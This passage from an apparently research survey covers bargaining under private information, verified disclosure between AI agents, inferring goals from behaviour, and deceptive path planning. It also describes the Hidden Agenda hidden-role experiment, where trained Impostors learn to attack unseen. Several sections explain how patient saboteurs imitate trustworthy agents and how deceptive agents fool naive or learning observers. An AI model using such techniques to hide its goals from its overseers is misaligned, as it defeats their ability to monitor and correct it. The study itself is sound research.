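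Any bargaining procedure can be converted into one where both sides report honestly to a coordinator, but the conversion doesn't recover the lost trades. In the honest version of the split-the-difference rule, the coordinator sets a price of (c + v + 0.5)/3 if v exceeds c by at least 1/4 and forbids the trade otherwise. If the owner reports 0.4 and the team reports 0.6, the coordinator knows that both would gain from a deal and must still refuse it. If people expected the coordinator to relent, they would start shading their reports.

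### War as a failed bargain

Both sides lose something in a war, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational countries would fight anyway. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) mention two of his explanations in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Countries may be unable to commit credibly to a peaceful alternative, and they have incentives to misrepresent private information such as their military strength.

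DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the second explanation with two countries that dispute a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if its army is strong, so a weak country 2 accepts any offer of at least 0.2, and a strong one accepts any offer of at least 0.6.

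If country 1 offers 0.6, it avoids war for certain and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak, but when country 2 is strong they fight and country 1 gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Suppose country 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that country 2 is strong. The low offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 on average, so country 1 makes it and accepts a 40% risk of war. If it had known that country 2 was strong, it would have offered 0.6 and kept 0.4 instead of 0.2. A strong country 2 can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because the announcement would be cheap talk.

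Military strength is an ability rather than a goal, but country 1 would face the same choice between a generous offer and a risky one if it didn't know how much country 2 minded the costs of fighting. The model shows how a war can start between two countries that both make sensible decisions, though we can't learn from it how many real wars started this way.

### Buyers and sellers in the laboratory

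Economists have tested the split-the-difference rule by giving people private costs and values and paying them according to their deals. Radner and Schotter (1989) report eight such experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*. The rule has many equilibria, some much less efficient than others, but people still captured a large portion of the possible gains, and their bids broadly resembled the equilibrium described above. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two more experiments, in which individuals' bids over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

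The theory predicts behaviour better here than in the lending game, perhaps partly because players don't have to randomise in this equilibrium. A buyer only has to learn how far below her value to bid.

People can do better than the theory allows if they talk first. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman) describes a design in which some pairs talked face to face before submitting their offers, some exchanged written messages and some did not communicate. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that communication, especially face to face, raised efficiency above the equilibrium level. The parties used what the researchers call dyadic strategies, agreeing on a single price that reflected both valuations.

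An owner with a cost of 0.4 and a team with a value of 0.6 could agree on 0.5 in conversation and both bid that price, whereas their equilibrium bids would not have led to a trade. They can still agree on 0.5 without being completely honest, for example if the owner claims a cost of 0.45 and the team a value of 0.55.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers procedures that include conversation. If everyone misled the others whenever doing so earned them more money, talk could not raise the average gain above the 84% limit. So when pairs beat the limit, some people must be giving up money they could have made by lying. They may dislike lying, or want to be fair to someone who has been open with them. If so, they care about more than the money, and the experimenter has misjudged their payoffs. Camerer and Weigelt's lenders seemed to expect similar motives in some borrowers. Bargainers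 without such motives might not reach the same efficiency.

### Haggling over used cars

In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2021) studied about 265,000 negotiations in the American wholesale used-car market, where dealers buy cars from other dealers, rental companies and banks. Each car first goes through an auction in which the seller has a secret minimum price. More than two-thirds of the time, the highest bid is below this price, and the seller and the highest bidder then make each other offers until they agree or give up.

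Because nobody can observe what a car is worth to a dealer, Larsen estimated the distribution of buyers' values from the auction prices and limits on sellers' values from their responses to the first offer. For example, a seller who accepts an offer presumably values the car at no more than that offer. He could then compare the actual deals with two benchmarks: trade whenever the buyer values the car more than the seller does, and the best that any procedure could achieve under Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions.

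The two benchmarks were close, differing by only about $9–59 per negotiation. Actual bargaining did much worse:

| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by fleet and lease companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from the best possible procedure | $377–1,123 | $223–834 |
| Share of possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Negotiations that fail although both sides could gain | 17–23% | 20–24% |

About 35% of the negotiations failed, so more than half of the failures were missed opportunities. The share of gains lost is close to the 16% in the uniform example only by coincidence, because very little of the loss here comes from the limit in the theorem.

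The $9–59 is what private values would cost under an ideal procedure, and designing one requires the traders and the designer to know how values and beliefs are distributed. Private values can do more harm in ordinary haggling, where a seller may reject a fair offer because she thinks the buyer will go higher, which she would not do if she knew his value. Larsen allows that the larger loss may arise because the dealers have settled into an inefficient equilibrium, because alternating offers are a poor procedure, or because the ideal procedure is too complicated to use.

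How people conduct a negotiation also seems to matter. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang studied tens of thousands of used-car negotiations in which an employee of a third-party company mediated by phone. High-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones. They did this by helping the two sides agree faster, not by pushing them to continue when they disagreed.

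In VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*, Larsen writes that nearly every academic study of bargaining data assumes efficiency. The usual models assume that each side knows what the item is worth to the other, so the two sides negotiate only when a deal would benefit both. A researcher who applied such a model to the used-car data would have to conclude that the seller valued the car more than the buyer did in every failed negotiation, which would be wrong more than half the time.

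### Declaring a false goal

Buyers and sellers conceal only how much they want something, but the computer agents analysed in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) can lie about what they want. Two agents announce their goals, then agree on a joint plan that divides the work according to those announcements. An agent's utility is the work it would have done to achieve its goal alone, minus the work it does in the joint plan.

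In one example, two agents rearrange blocks. Agent 1 wants the black block on top of a grey block in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the white block on top of a grey block in slot 1. Either goal would take 8 operations alone. Together they can achieve both in 8 operations, with one agent doing 2 and the other 6. If they are honest, they toss a coin for the easier role, so each expects to do 4 operations and gets an expected utility of 8 − 4 = 4.

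Now suppose agent 1 says it would accept the black block on any block in slot 2. Agent 1 could achieve this alone in 2 operations, so it can refuse to do more than 2, and agent 2 does the other 6. The arrangement that satisfies agent 2 and agent 1's false goal happens to satisfy agent 1's real goal as well, so agent 1 gets 8 − 2 = 6 and agent 2 gets only 2. Agent 1 could also invent a different goal, such as an empty slot 3 and nothing on top of the black block, and get the same 6.

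An agent can also gain by lying when the agents' goals conflict. In another example, each agent wants to reverse a different stack and leave the other alone. Honest agents toss a fair coin to decide whose goal to carry out together, and each expects a utility of 2. If agent 1 falsely claims that it would also accept an arrangement that takes less work and would get in agent 2's way, the agents agree on a weighted coin that favours agent 1 with probability 4/7. Agent 1's expected utility rises to about 2.57, and agent 2's falls to about 1.43.

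These lies move utility from one agent to the other without reducing the total. But Zlotkin and Rosenschein warn that if all agents understate how much a goal is worth to them, they may fail to reach an agreement that honest agents would have reached.

They could design a mechanism that made honesty the best policy when the agents' goals were known and only the worth of each goal was private. They couldn't find one for cases where the goals themselves were private. Even when only worth was private, they had to choose between two imperfect mechanisms. When both agents claim that their goals aren't worth achieving alone, the strict mechanism ends the negotiation and the tolerant one lets it continue. The strict mechanism discourages false claims better, but it also blocks useful deals between agents whose claims are true. The coordinator who had to refuse the domain-name deal faced the same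 trade-off.

An agent's goal is sometimes easier to see than the value the agent places on it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars approaching an intersection. Each driver can tell from the other's lane where that car is going, but not how much going first matters to the other driver.

### Disclosure with conditions

If the team could prove its value, for example by opening its accounts to the owner, it might not need to bargain over claims. A team with a low value would open its accounts to get a lower price. The owner would then expect a team that kept its accounts closed to have a higher value than average, so teams with slightly higher values would open theirs too. This continues until only the team with the highest possible value has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling, and where it works, a team's ability to prove its value can be enough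 to solve the problem.

Unravelling fails in DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example because country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess its army would learn which, and country 1 could then make a sneak attack. Country 2 would gain little from proving its strength anyway, because with the numbers above, country 1 would raise its offer only to 0.6, which is what a strong country 2 already expects from war. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a wider class of cases in which someone who learns the other side's type will offer the least that side would accept. It finds that in some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence can end up worse off than if it had none.

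DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is for each agent to submit a commitment device that discloses the agent's private information and carries out an agreed plan only if the other agent's device does the same. Otherwise the device discloses nothing and punishes the other agent. For example, country 1 could use its device to commit to giving country 2 0.7 of the territory if country 2 is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and to not launching a sneak attack. Country 2's device would admit inspectors only after verifying that commitment. Both countries would do better than by fighting, whether country 2 is strong or weak.

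DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives every player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. This includes fully efficient outcomes in Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting. The proof of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem relied on the procedure having to pay a team with a value of 0.6 not to pose as one with a value of 0.5. Verified disclosure makes that pretense impossible, so the payment is no longer needed.

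They also show how computer programs could act as the devices by reading each other's source code. Two programs that always simulate each other before acting could run forever, so each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other. A player can exploit this by deviating, but can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

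For any of this to work, the agents must be able to verify that disclosed information is true and that the source code an agent shows is the code that controls its behaviour. They must also check the code without learning private information from it too early. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

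They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 could meet these requirements. An agent's commitments may be buried in the parameters of a neural network, where an agent from another developer can't interpret them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that agents may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or source code. Goals may be especially hard to verify. Inspectors can count an army's guns, but it is less clear how the domain-name team could prove that it would pay 0.6 and no more. Its accounts would show what it could afford, which may be very different from the most it would pay.

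### Whether more capable agents would bargain better

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of ways that groups of AI agents could fail, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that general progress in AI may not solve these problems by default. The problems come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. An agent that doesn't know the other side's limits has to weigh a better deal against the risk of no deal, and sometimes the two sides' demands will be incompatible.

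Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem supports this argument because it assumes traders who make no mistakes. The laboratory results suggest that more strategic agents could do worse, since people seem to do better than the theoretical limit partly by not telling lies that would profit them. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which a negotiating program trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate people, though one experiment with an old program is weak evidence about current agents. The used-car data are evidence against the argument. Most of the loss was beyond what the theorem requires, so better bargainers or a better procedure could in principle recover much of it.

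More capable agents could also make the remedies easier to use. Hammond and colleagues note that the revelation principle has had limited practical use because of the computation it requires, and that more powerful agents might overcome this. They also suggest that conditional disclosure could be easier for AI agents than for people, because AI agents consist of code and could use cryptography and tools for interpreting neural networks. But an agent that reasons better isn't necessarily easier for others to inspect, so developers would have to build in transparency and agree on how to check it.

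## Theory and algorithms: reading a goal from behaviour

Agents that can't inspect each other's code can still watch what the others do. A saboteur has to do damage at some point, and a walker who wants to leave a courtyard by the left-hand door eventually goes through it. One could therefore argue that hidden goals do little harm, because an attentive observer will work them out.

This is a good argument about agents that don't know or care that anyone is watching. It is much weaker for agents that do.

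### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning goes the other way, from actions to the goals that would explain them:

1. List the possible goals and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each goal, calculate how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the observed actions.
3. Multiply each prior by that likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

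Step 2 needs a model of how agents choose. If the observer assumed that agents always take the shortest route, a single detour would rule out the real goal. A common solution is to assume that agents make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(a | g) = exp(−k · c(a, g)) / Σ exp(−k · c(a′, g)).

Here c(a, g) is the extra cost of action a to an agent with goal g, the sum is over all available actions a′, and k measures how reliably the agent avoids extra costs.

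Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from A at one end and ten from B at the other. If it wants A, a step towards B adds two steps to its route, one away and one back. If each extra step makes an action half as likely, which means k = ln 2, a step the wrong way is a quarter as likely as a step the right way. So an agent that wants A moves towards A with probability 0.8, and one that wants B does so with probability 0.2.

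The observer now sees three moves towards A. An agent that wants A makes them with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and one that wants B with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the evidence favours A by 64 to 1. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the observer should be 98.5% sure that the agent wants A. Even if only one agent in ten wanted A, the observer should be about 88% sure.

*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) criticises the standard benchmark for goal-recognition methods because real agents can follow different, equally good plans to the same goal. A method might score well on one planner's plans but fail on another's, even when the goals are the same. The paper proposes measuring how much a method's answers change when the agent takes a different route to the same goal.

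### When some agents imitate others

The figure of 64 to 1 assumes that agents that want B go for it openly. Suppose instead that half of them imitate agents that want A. An agent that wants B then makes three moves towards A with probability

0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.26,

and the evidence favours A by only 0.512 / 0.26, or about 2 to 1. Starting from even odds, the observer should be 66% sure of A, not 98.5%.

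Watching for longer doesn't help much:

| Moves towards A | Nobody imitates | One in ten imitates | Half imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 | 1.97 to 1 |
| 10 | About 1,000,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

If a fraction m of the agents that want B perfectly imitate agents that want A, an agent's behaviour can never favour A by more than 1/m to 1. If half of them imitate, an observer who wrongly assumes that none do will be almost certain after ten moves that the agent wants A, although the evidence favours A by only 2 to 1.

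The trial period for newcomers had the same limit. At a prior of 0.6, half of the saboteurs helped, so a builder was only twice as likely to help as a saboteur. An observer also can't measure m once and rely on it, because agents have more reason to imitate when the observer starts trusting what it sees.

Keyhole plan recognition in effect sets m to zero. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) still does this, although it lets the observer act in the environment to identify the goal sooner. A program can also learn to predict hidden roles from recorded games, and researchers can ask a language model to track what others want, but neither approach removes the problem of imitation.

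The limit holds only while the agent keeps up the imitation. In the corridor, an agent that wants B adds two steps to its route for every step it takes towards A, and it has to turn round eventually. The observer should therefore give most weight to behaviour that an agent could fake only by setting back its real goal.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An agent that imitates predicts what the observer will conclude, and the observer can try to predict that prediction. Interactive POMDPs can model this reasoning. An ordinary POMDP is like the warehouse robots' Dec-POMDP, but with a single agent. In the interactive version, the agent also assigns probabilities to models of the other agent, including what that agent wants and believes.

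*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) builds these beliefs from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. Foxabbott and colleagues similarly work upwards from a fixed bottom level.

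In the corridor, a level-0 walker ignores the observer and heads straight for its goal. A level-1 observer assumes that all walkers do this, so after three moves towards one goal it puts the odds at 64 to 1 in favour of that goal. A level-2 walker that wants B expects this inference, so it starts by moving towards A. A level-3 observer expects the trick. Whatever level an agent reasons at, another agent one level deeper can take advantage of it.

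Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) argue in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that this weakness has no direct solution, and they propose a workaround. Their agent checks whether the other's behaviour fits any of its models. If it doesn't, the agent concludes that it is being deceived, even though it can't tell how, and switches to a policy designed to deter the deceiver. In a mixed-motive game and a zero-sum game, this led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation. The software team could do something similar by withholding the server password whenever a newcomer's behaviour fits none of the team's models. But this can't catch a saboteur that behaves exactly as a builder would.

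Deeper reasoning also takes much more computation. To predict a level-2 walker, an observer has to solve the planning problem of every level-2 walker it considers possible. Each of those problems requires solving the problem of every level-1 observer the walker considers possible, and so on down the levels. With ten candidate models at each level, a level-1 agent has 10 other planning problems to solve, a level-2 agent has 110 and a level-3 agent has 1,110. Looking further ahead adds more computation, because each agent's beliefs depend on what it will have seen by then. According to *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012), the computation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, the number of steps ahead and the complexity of the state space.

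Harsanyi's complaint that nested beliefs are cumbersome to write down applies to computers too. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) shows that a computer can't, in general, represent beliefs at level 2 or above unless the modeller limits their complexity.

Nested reasoning sometimes takes little computation. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the computation grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning, because every agent sees the full state and the planner needs just one model of each agent at each level. This efficiency also depends partly on treating the other agent's goal as known. The planner needs that agent's rewards to solve its model, and if the agent could have several goals, the planner would need a model for each and a belief about which is right.

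### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The observer in the corridor started with a list of two possible goals. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked what an observer can learn about an agent's goal without such a list, if the observer knows how the environment works and what the agent does in every state.

Let R be the rewards in every state, and let γ be a number below 1 that says how much the agent values a reward one step later. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent acts as observed, and let Pₐ be the same table if it took action a instead. The observed behaviour is optimal exactly when

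(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state and for every action a, where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state. The condition therefore means that the agent's own choice leads to states that are at least as good, on average, as any alternative.

Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of 0 everywhere always does, because it gives the agent no reason to act differently. If two reward functions pass, so does their sum. A walker that goes to A may want to be at A, want to avoid B, or enjoy that end of the corridor. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin while keeping the rewards small. This narrows the choice, but the behaviour does not show that the chosen function is the true one.

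The ambiguity becomes a problem when the possible goals lead to the same behaviour now but different behaviour later. A builder and a patient saboteur both write good code before they get access to the release server. An observer who can change the situation can rule out some explanations, for example by blocking the way to A and seeing whether the walker waits or heads for B. The software team could similarly give the newcomer access to a fake server, though this works only if the newcomer thinks the server is real.

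### Hostile or incompetent

Inverse planning also needs an assumption about the agent's competence, such as the rule that each extra step makes an action half as likely. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't justify this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

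Suppose the chess player who may have taken a bribe leaves his queen undefended. He may be a weak player trying to win or a skilled player trying to lose. Both explanations can fit any number of games if the observer is free to adjust the assumed level of skill.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of the player's moves isn't enough to identify his goal, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the player is perfectly rational and wants to make exactly the moves he makes. Another is that he is perfectly irrational, always does the opposite of what would serve him, and wants to avoid exactly those moves. To rule these out, the observer needs an assumption that doesn't come from the moves, such as that someone who has practised for ten years would usually rather win.

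The result shows that an observer's conclusions depend on assumptions that a hostile agent can exploit, as a saboteur does when it passes off damage as an honest mistake. It doesn't show that reading goals is hopeless, since people make such assumptions all the time and often judge each other's goals well.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

The team might not need to know the newcomer's goal if it could predict what the newcomer will do. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which players learn to make such predictions. Their players repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the others', sees all past actions, and chooses its best strategy given its beliefs about how the others will play. The most important condition is that the players' beliefs don't rule out anything that could actually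 happen. Players meet this condition if, for example, each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using.

If these conditions hold, the players' predictions eventually become almost correct, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

This result offers the software team only limited reassurance, because players learn to predict what will happen, not what would happen if they did something else. If the team never gives the newcomer access to the server, it may predict the newcomer's good behaviour perfectly and never learn that it is a saboteur. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that players learn in time. If a saboteur plans to behave well for 24 months and then strike, a team that gave this plan a tiny probability may only start making good predictions in month 25, once the attack has begun.

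The condition on beliefs can also be impossible to meet. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied games like matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player's payoffs include small random amounts, drawn before the first round, that the other player doesn't know. They showed that rational players can't learn to predict each other in such games, whatever learning method they use. The players' predictions continue to be substantially wrong some of the time.

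Roughly, this is because good predictions would bring the players close to equilibrium, where both choose heads about half the time. But a rational player randomises only if heads and tails look equally good to it, and the random amounts make an exact tie almost impossible, so each player nearly always has a definite best choice. An opponent that expects even odds is therefore badly wrong, while one that predicts the choice correctly will exploit it, which gives the player a reason to choose differently.

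The result applies only to games with unknown payoffs where players benefit from being unpredictable, as the attacker and defender of the two servers do. Ruth, by contrast, could quickly learn which research problem Carl prefers, because he gains nothing by surprising her.

### Hiding a destination

In deceptive path planning, an agent uses goal recognition to work out what an observer would infer at each point along a route, then chooses a route that hides its destination. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places, while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one.

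Their observer compares how much closer the agent has come to each possible goal. For goal g, starting point s and current location n, it calculates

d(n, g) − d(s, g),

where d is the length of the shortest route. The lower this number, the more likely the goal. After three moves towards A in the corridor, it is −3 for A and 3 for B. If each of the six steps between them halves the odds of B, the evidence is 64 to 1 again. Only the starting point and the current location matter, so the agent can calculate in advance what the observer would believe at every place on the map.

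Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the observer thinks the real goal is more likely than any other, and deceptive if not. An agent can hide its destination by making several goals look about equally likely, or suggest a false one by making a decoy look more likely than the real goal. If the convoy only hides its destination, the assassin may still guess right, whereas a successful decoy sends the assassin to the wrong place.

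Every path that the observer can follow to the end eventually reveals the goal. The last deceptive point is the last place on the path where the real goal isn't the most likely one to the observer. Masters and Sardina measure how late this point comes by its distance from the real goal, not by the number of steps taken, because an agent could take many steps around a decoy without getting any closer to its real goal.

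Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. Consider a point on the shortest route between the goals, at distance r from the real one. The observer finds the two goals equally likely there if

r − a = (c − r) − b, so r = (c + a − b)/2.

With several decoys, the agent uses the one that gives the smallest r. Every step closer to the real goal than this is truthful.

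If a courtyard has two doors, each 10 metres from the entrance and 4 metres apart, r is 2, so a walker can keep the guard unsure until 2 metres from the door. In the corridor, A and B are 20 steps apart and r is 10, so an agent that wants B can't take a step towards it without revealing its goal. If the decoy is directly behind the real goal, r is 0, and the agent can walk straight to its goal without revealing which one it wants until it stops.

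Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of route on 50 problems based on video-game maps, adding three extra possible goals to each. They checked whether each route was still deceptive at various points before it came within distance r of the real goal:

| Route | Average length | Deceptive 10% of the way | Deceptive 50% of the way | Deceptive 99% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
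| To the decoy, then to the real goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Through a point at about distance r | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, favouring the decoy where possible | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Shortest route that avoids truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going to the decoy first made the route 74% longer than the shortest one. The last kind of route was just as deceptive and only 15% longer than the shortest. It took thousands of times longer to compute, though most of the computation could be done once per map. Even the shortest routes were often deceptive at first, presumably because routes to different places often start the same way.

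So deception can take little extra effort, at least against this observer. But the observer is a formula, which Masters and Sardina call naive because it doesn't account for deception. They note that a person who saw the agent reach the decoy and keep walking would know at once that the decoy wasn't the goal, while the formula would fail to identify the real goal until the agent came within distance r of it. They consider a naive observer reasonable for a first encounter, but expect an observer that sees the agent repeatedly to adapt. Price, Pereira and colleagues, in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, have since extended the approach to planning problems that don't involve routes.

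### Observers that expect deception

Much of the work on reading goals assumes a naive agent, and much of the work on hiding goals assumes a naive observer. For example, *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) assumes that the observer doesn't know the agent may be trying to trick her, and notes that dropping this assumption would typically require game theory.

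In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) study a game in which an attacker travels to one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which. As the attacker moves, a defender receives resources and must immediately commit them to one goal or the other. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal when the game ends. Both sides know the prior probabilities of the two goals, and the researchers solve for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

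The defender's equilibrium strategy is surprisingly simple. Call the goal with the higher prior the favourite. After each move, the defender commits to the favourite with probability

(new progress towards the favourite) / (length of the move),

and otherwise commits to the other goal. Progress is new only if the attacker is now closer to the favourite than it has ever been. An attacker that wants the favourite must cover the whole distance to it sooner or later, so it faces the same expected resources however many detours it takes, as long as it stays away from the other goal.

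Detours therefore carry no penalty for this attacker, and it can use them to provide cover for an attacker that wants the other goal. In one example, the favourite has a prior of 0.6. An attacker that wants it leaves the shared route early with probability 1/3 and late with probability 2/3. If the attacker stays on the shared route past the early exit, the favourite accounts for 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 of the original probability, the same as the other goal, so the defender faces even odds.

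On the 10 × 10 grid in this example, the equilibrium defender put an average of 11.4 units of resources at the real goal. A defender that used a standard naive formula and always backed the goal that looked more likely put 11 there. Expecting deception improved the result by less than 4%. But the attacker played its equilibrium strategy, not the best strategy against a naive defender, so the naive defender could do worse in practice.

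Rostobaya and colleagues also tried larger grids, with 200 random maps for each density of obstacles. Without obstacles, the naive defender did just as well as the equilibrium one. With more obstacles, hiding the goal helped the attacker less on average, but the benefit varied more from map to map. In some layouts, the attacker's best option was to go straight to its goal. Kulkarni and Fu (2021), in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, similarly found that an agent with secret actions gained nothing from deception if it had to be sure of reaching its target in a finite number of steps, but could gain if reaching it with probability 1 was enough.

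These results suggest that an observer can handle deception well if it knows the possible goals and their probabilities. Rostobaya and colleagues assume both, along with a common prior, which Harsanyi's lottery also required.

### Observers that learn from experience

An observer that doesn't know how often agents deceive could try to learn it. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network as the observer of the same agent over 400 trips, on maps with five possible goals. On each trip, the network received the first 40–60% of the path and estimated the probability of each goal. It then received the real goal and the full path, and updated itself. The agent had access to the network's estimate and could also adapt.

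Deceptive agents with largely fixed routes did well at first, but the network soon learned to recognise them. The goal of an agent that adjusted its route after every trip also became easier to identify, because each adjustment responded to an earlier, weaker version of the network. The most successful agent also updated its starting strategy every two trips, using a method called Deceptive Meta Planning. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, it kept the network's estimate for the real goal lower than the other agents did throughout, though its paths were slightly longer.

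Cao and colleagues report these results as curves, without exact figures in the text. They also tested the agents against pirates that chased them to whichever goal the network rated most likely. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the network gained experience, but the increase was slower for agents using the new method.

In theory, Deceptive Meta Planning works a little like LOLA, because it takes into account how the agent's path will change what the observer learns. The formal argument for this relies on second-order terms, which measure how the agent's choices affect later updates, but the version that Cao and colleagues tested leaves them out to save computation. Its success may therefore come less from anticipating the observer than from varying its routes, which it did much more than the agent that adjusted after every trip.

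The network was also given the real goal after every trip, information that many observers lack. The software team would have this information only if every saboteur eventually exposed itself. If some never do, the team will record them as builders, and learning from those records will make the next patient saboteur look more trustworthy.

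## Experiments: trained agents and exact solutions in hidden-role games

Testing how well agents conceal their goals requires knowing what those goals are. Hidden-role games make this easy because the rules assign them. Typically, a small team knows who is on which side and a larger team does not. The larger team could vote out the small team's members if it knew who they were. Like a software saboteur, the small team's members therefore have to behave like the players they are working against until they can do some damage unseen.

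### Hidden Agenda

Kopparapu and colleagues set this problem in a two-dimensional world where each player sees only its surroundings. The four Crewmates fetch fuel cells from the corners of the map, carrying at most two at a time, and drop them down a grate in the middle. The Impostor can carry fuel too, so it can pretend to work. It can also fire a beam that freezes a Crewmate for the rest of the game, but it has to wait before firing again.

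A vote begins when a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees the Impostor freeze someone, or after 200 time steps without a vote. For 25 steps, the players can only vote for someone or abstain. They see how the others voted one step earlier and can change their own votes. These visible votes are their only explicit way to communicate. A player with at least half of the final votes goes to jail for the rest of the game.

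The Crewmates win if they deliver enough fuel or vote out the Impostor. The Impostor wins when only one Crewmate is still active, and the game is a draw after 3,000 steps. Each winner gets 4 points and each loser gets −4. Players also get smaller rewards during the game, such as 0.25 for a Crewmate that picks up a fuel cell and 1 for an Impostor that freezes someone.

Kopparapu and colleagues started with a standard actor-critic program. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how many points the agent can expect. When a game goes better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor's recent choices more likely.

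They then made two changes that used the players' true roles. First, they showed the critic the roles and each player's distance from the agent. A Crewmate standing next to another player is safe if that player is a Crewmate and in danger if it is the Impostor. Without the roles, the critic has to average the two cases, so its estimates are noisier. Second, they trained the program to predict every player's role from its memory of the game, penalising wrong predictions. The actor never saw the true roles, but it used the same memory, so it could benefit from any information about them stored there.

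The researchers trained agents with the modified program in ten runs of a billion time steps each. In five runs, the Impostor came to win mainly by freezing Crewmates. In the other five, the Crewmates came to win, mainly by voting in three runs and mainly by delivering fuel in two. The Impostor dominated all ten runs with the standard program. If the changes had made no difference, there would be only about a 1.6% chance of all five Crewmate successes occurring in the modified runs, so the changes probably helped. The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

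The Crewmates' role predictions improved early in the runs they went on to dominate. By the end, prediction error was similar in all runs, presumably because the Impostors had become harder to recognise. Some Impostors also learned to freeze Crewmates only when nobody else was there to see it.

In the runs won by delivering fuel, Crewmates tended to work in pairs, and partners usually voted the same way. They could still jail the wrong player. In one game, the Impostor followed a pink Crewmate, fired and missed. The others apparently couldn't tell which of the two had fired, and they jailed the pink one. The Impostor then fired at a green Crewmate and missed, and the green Crewmate voted to jail the Impostor at almost every step until enough others agreed.

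Kopparapu and colleagues call the three outcomes equilibria but note that these are not Nash equilibria. One side became so effective that the other received too little feedback to learn a reply, even if a good reply existed. The even split between Impostor and Crewmate runs is therefore weak evidence of which side the game favours. The researchers also chose the game's settings to produce varied strategies, after trying each setting only once.

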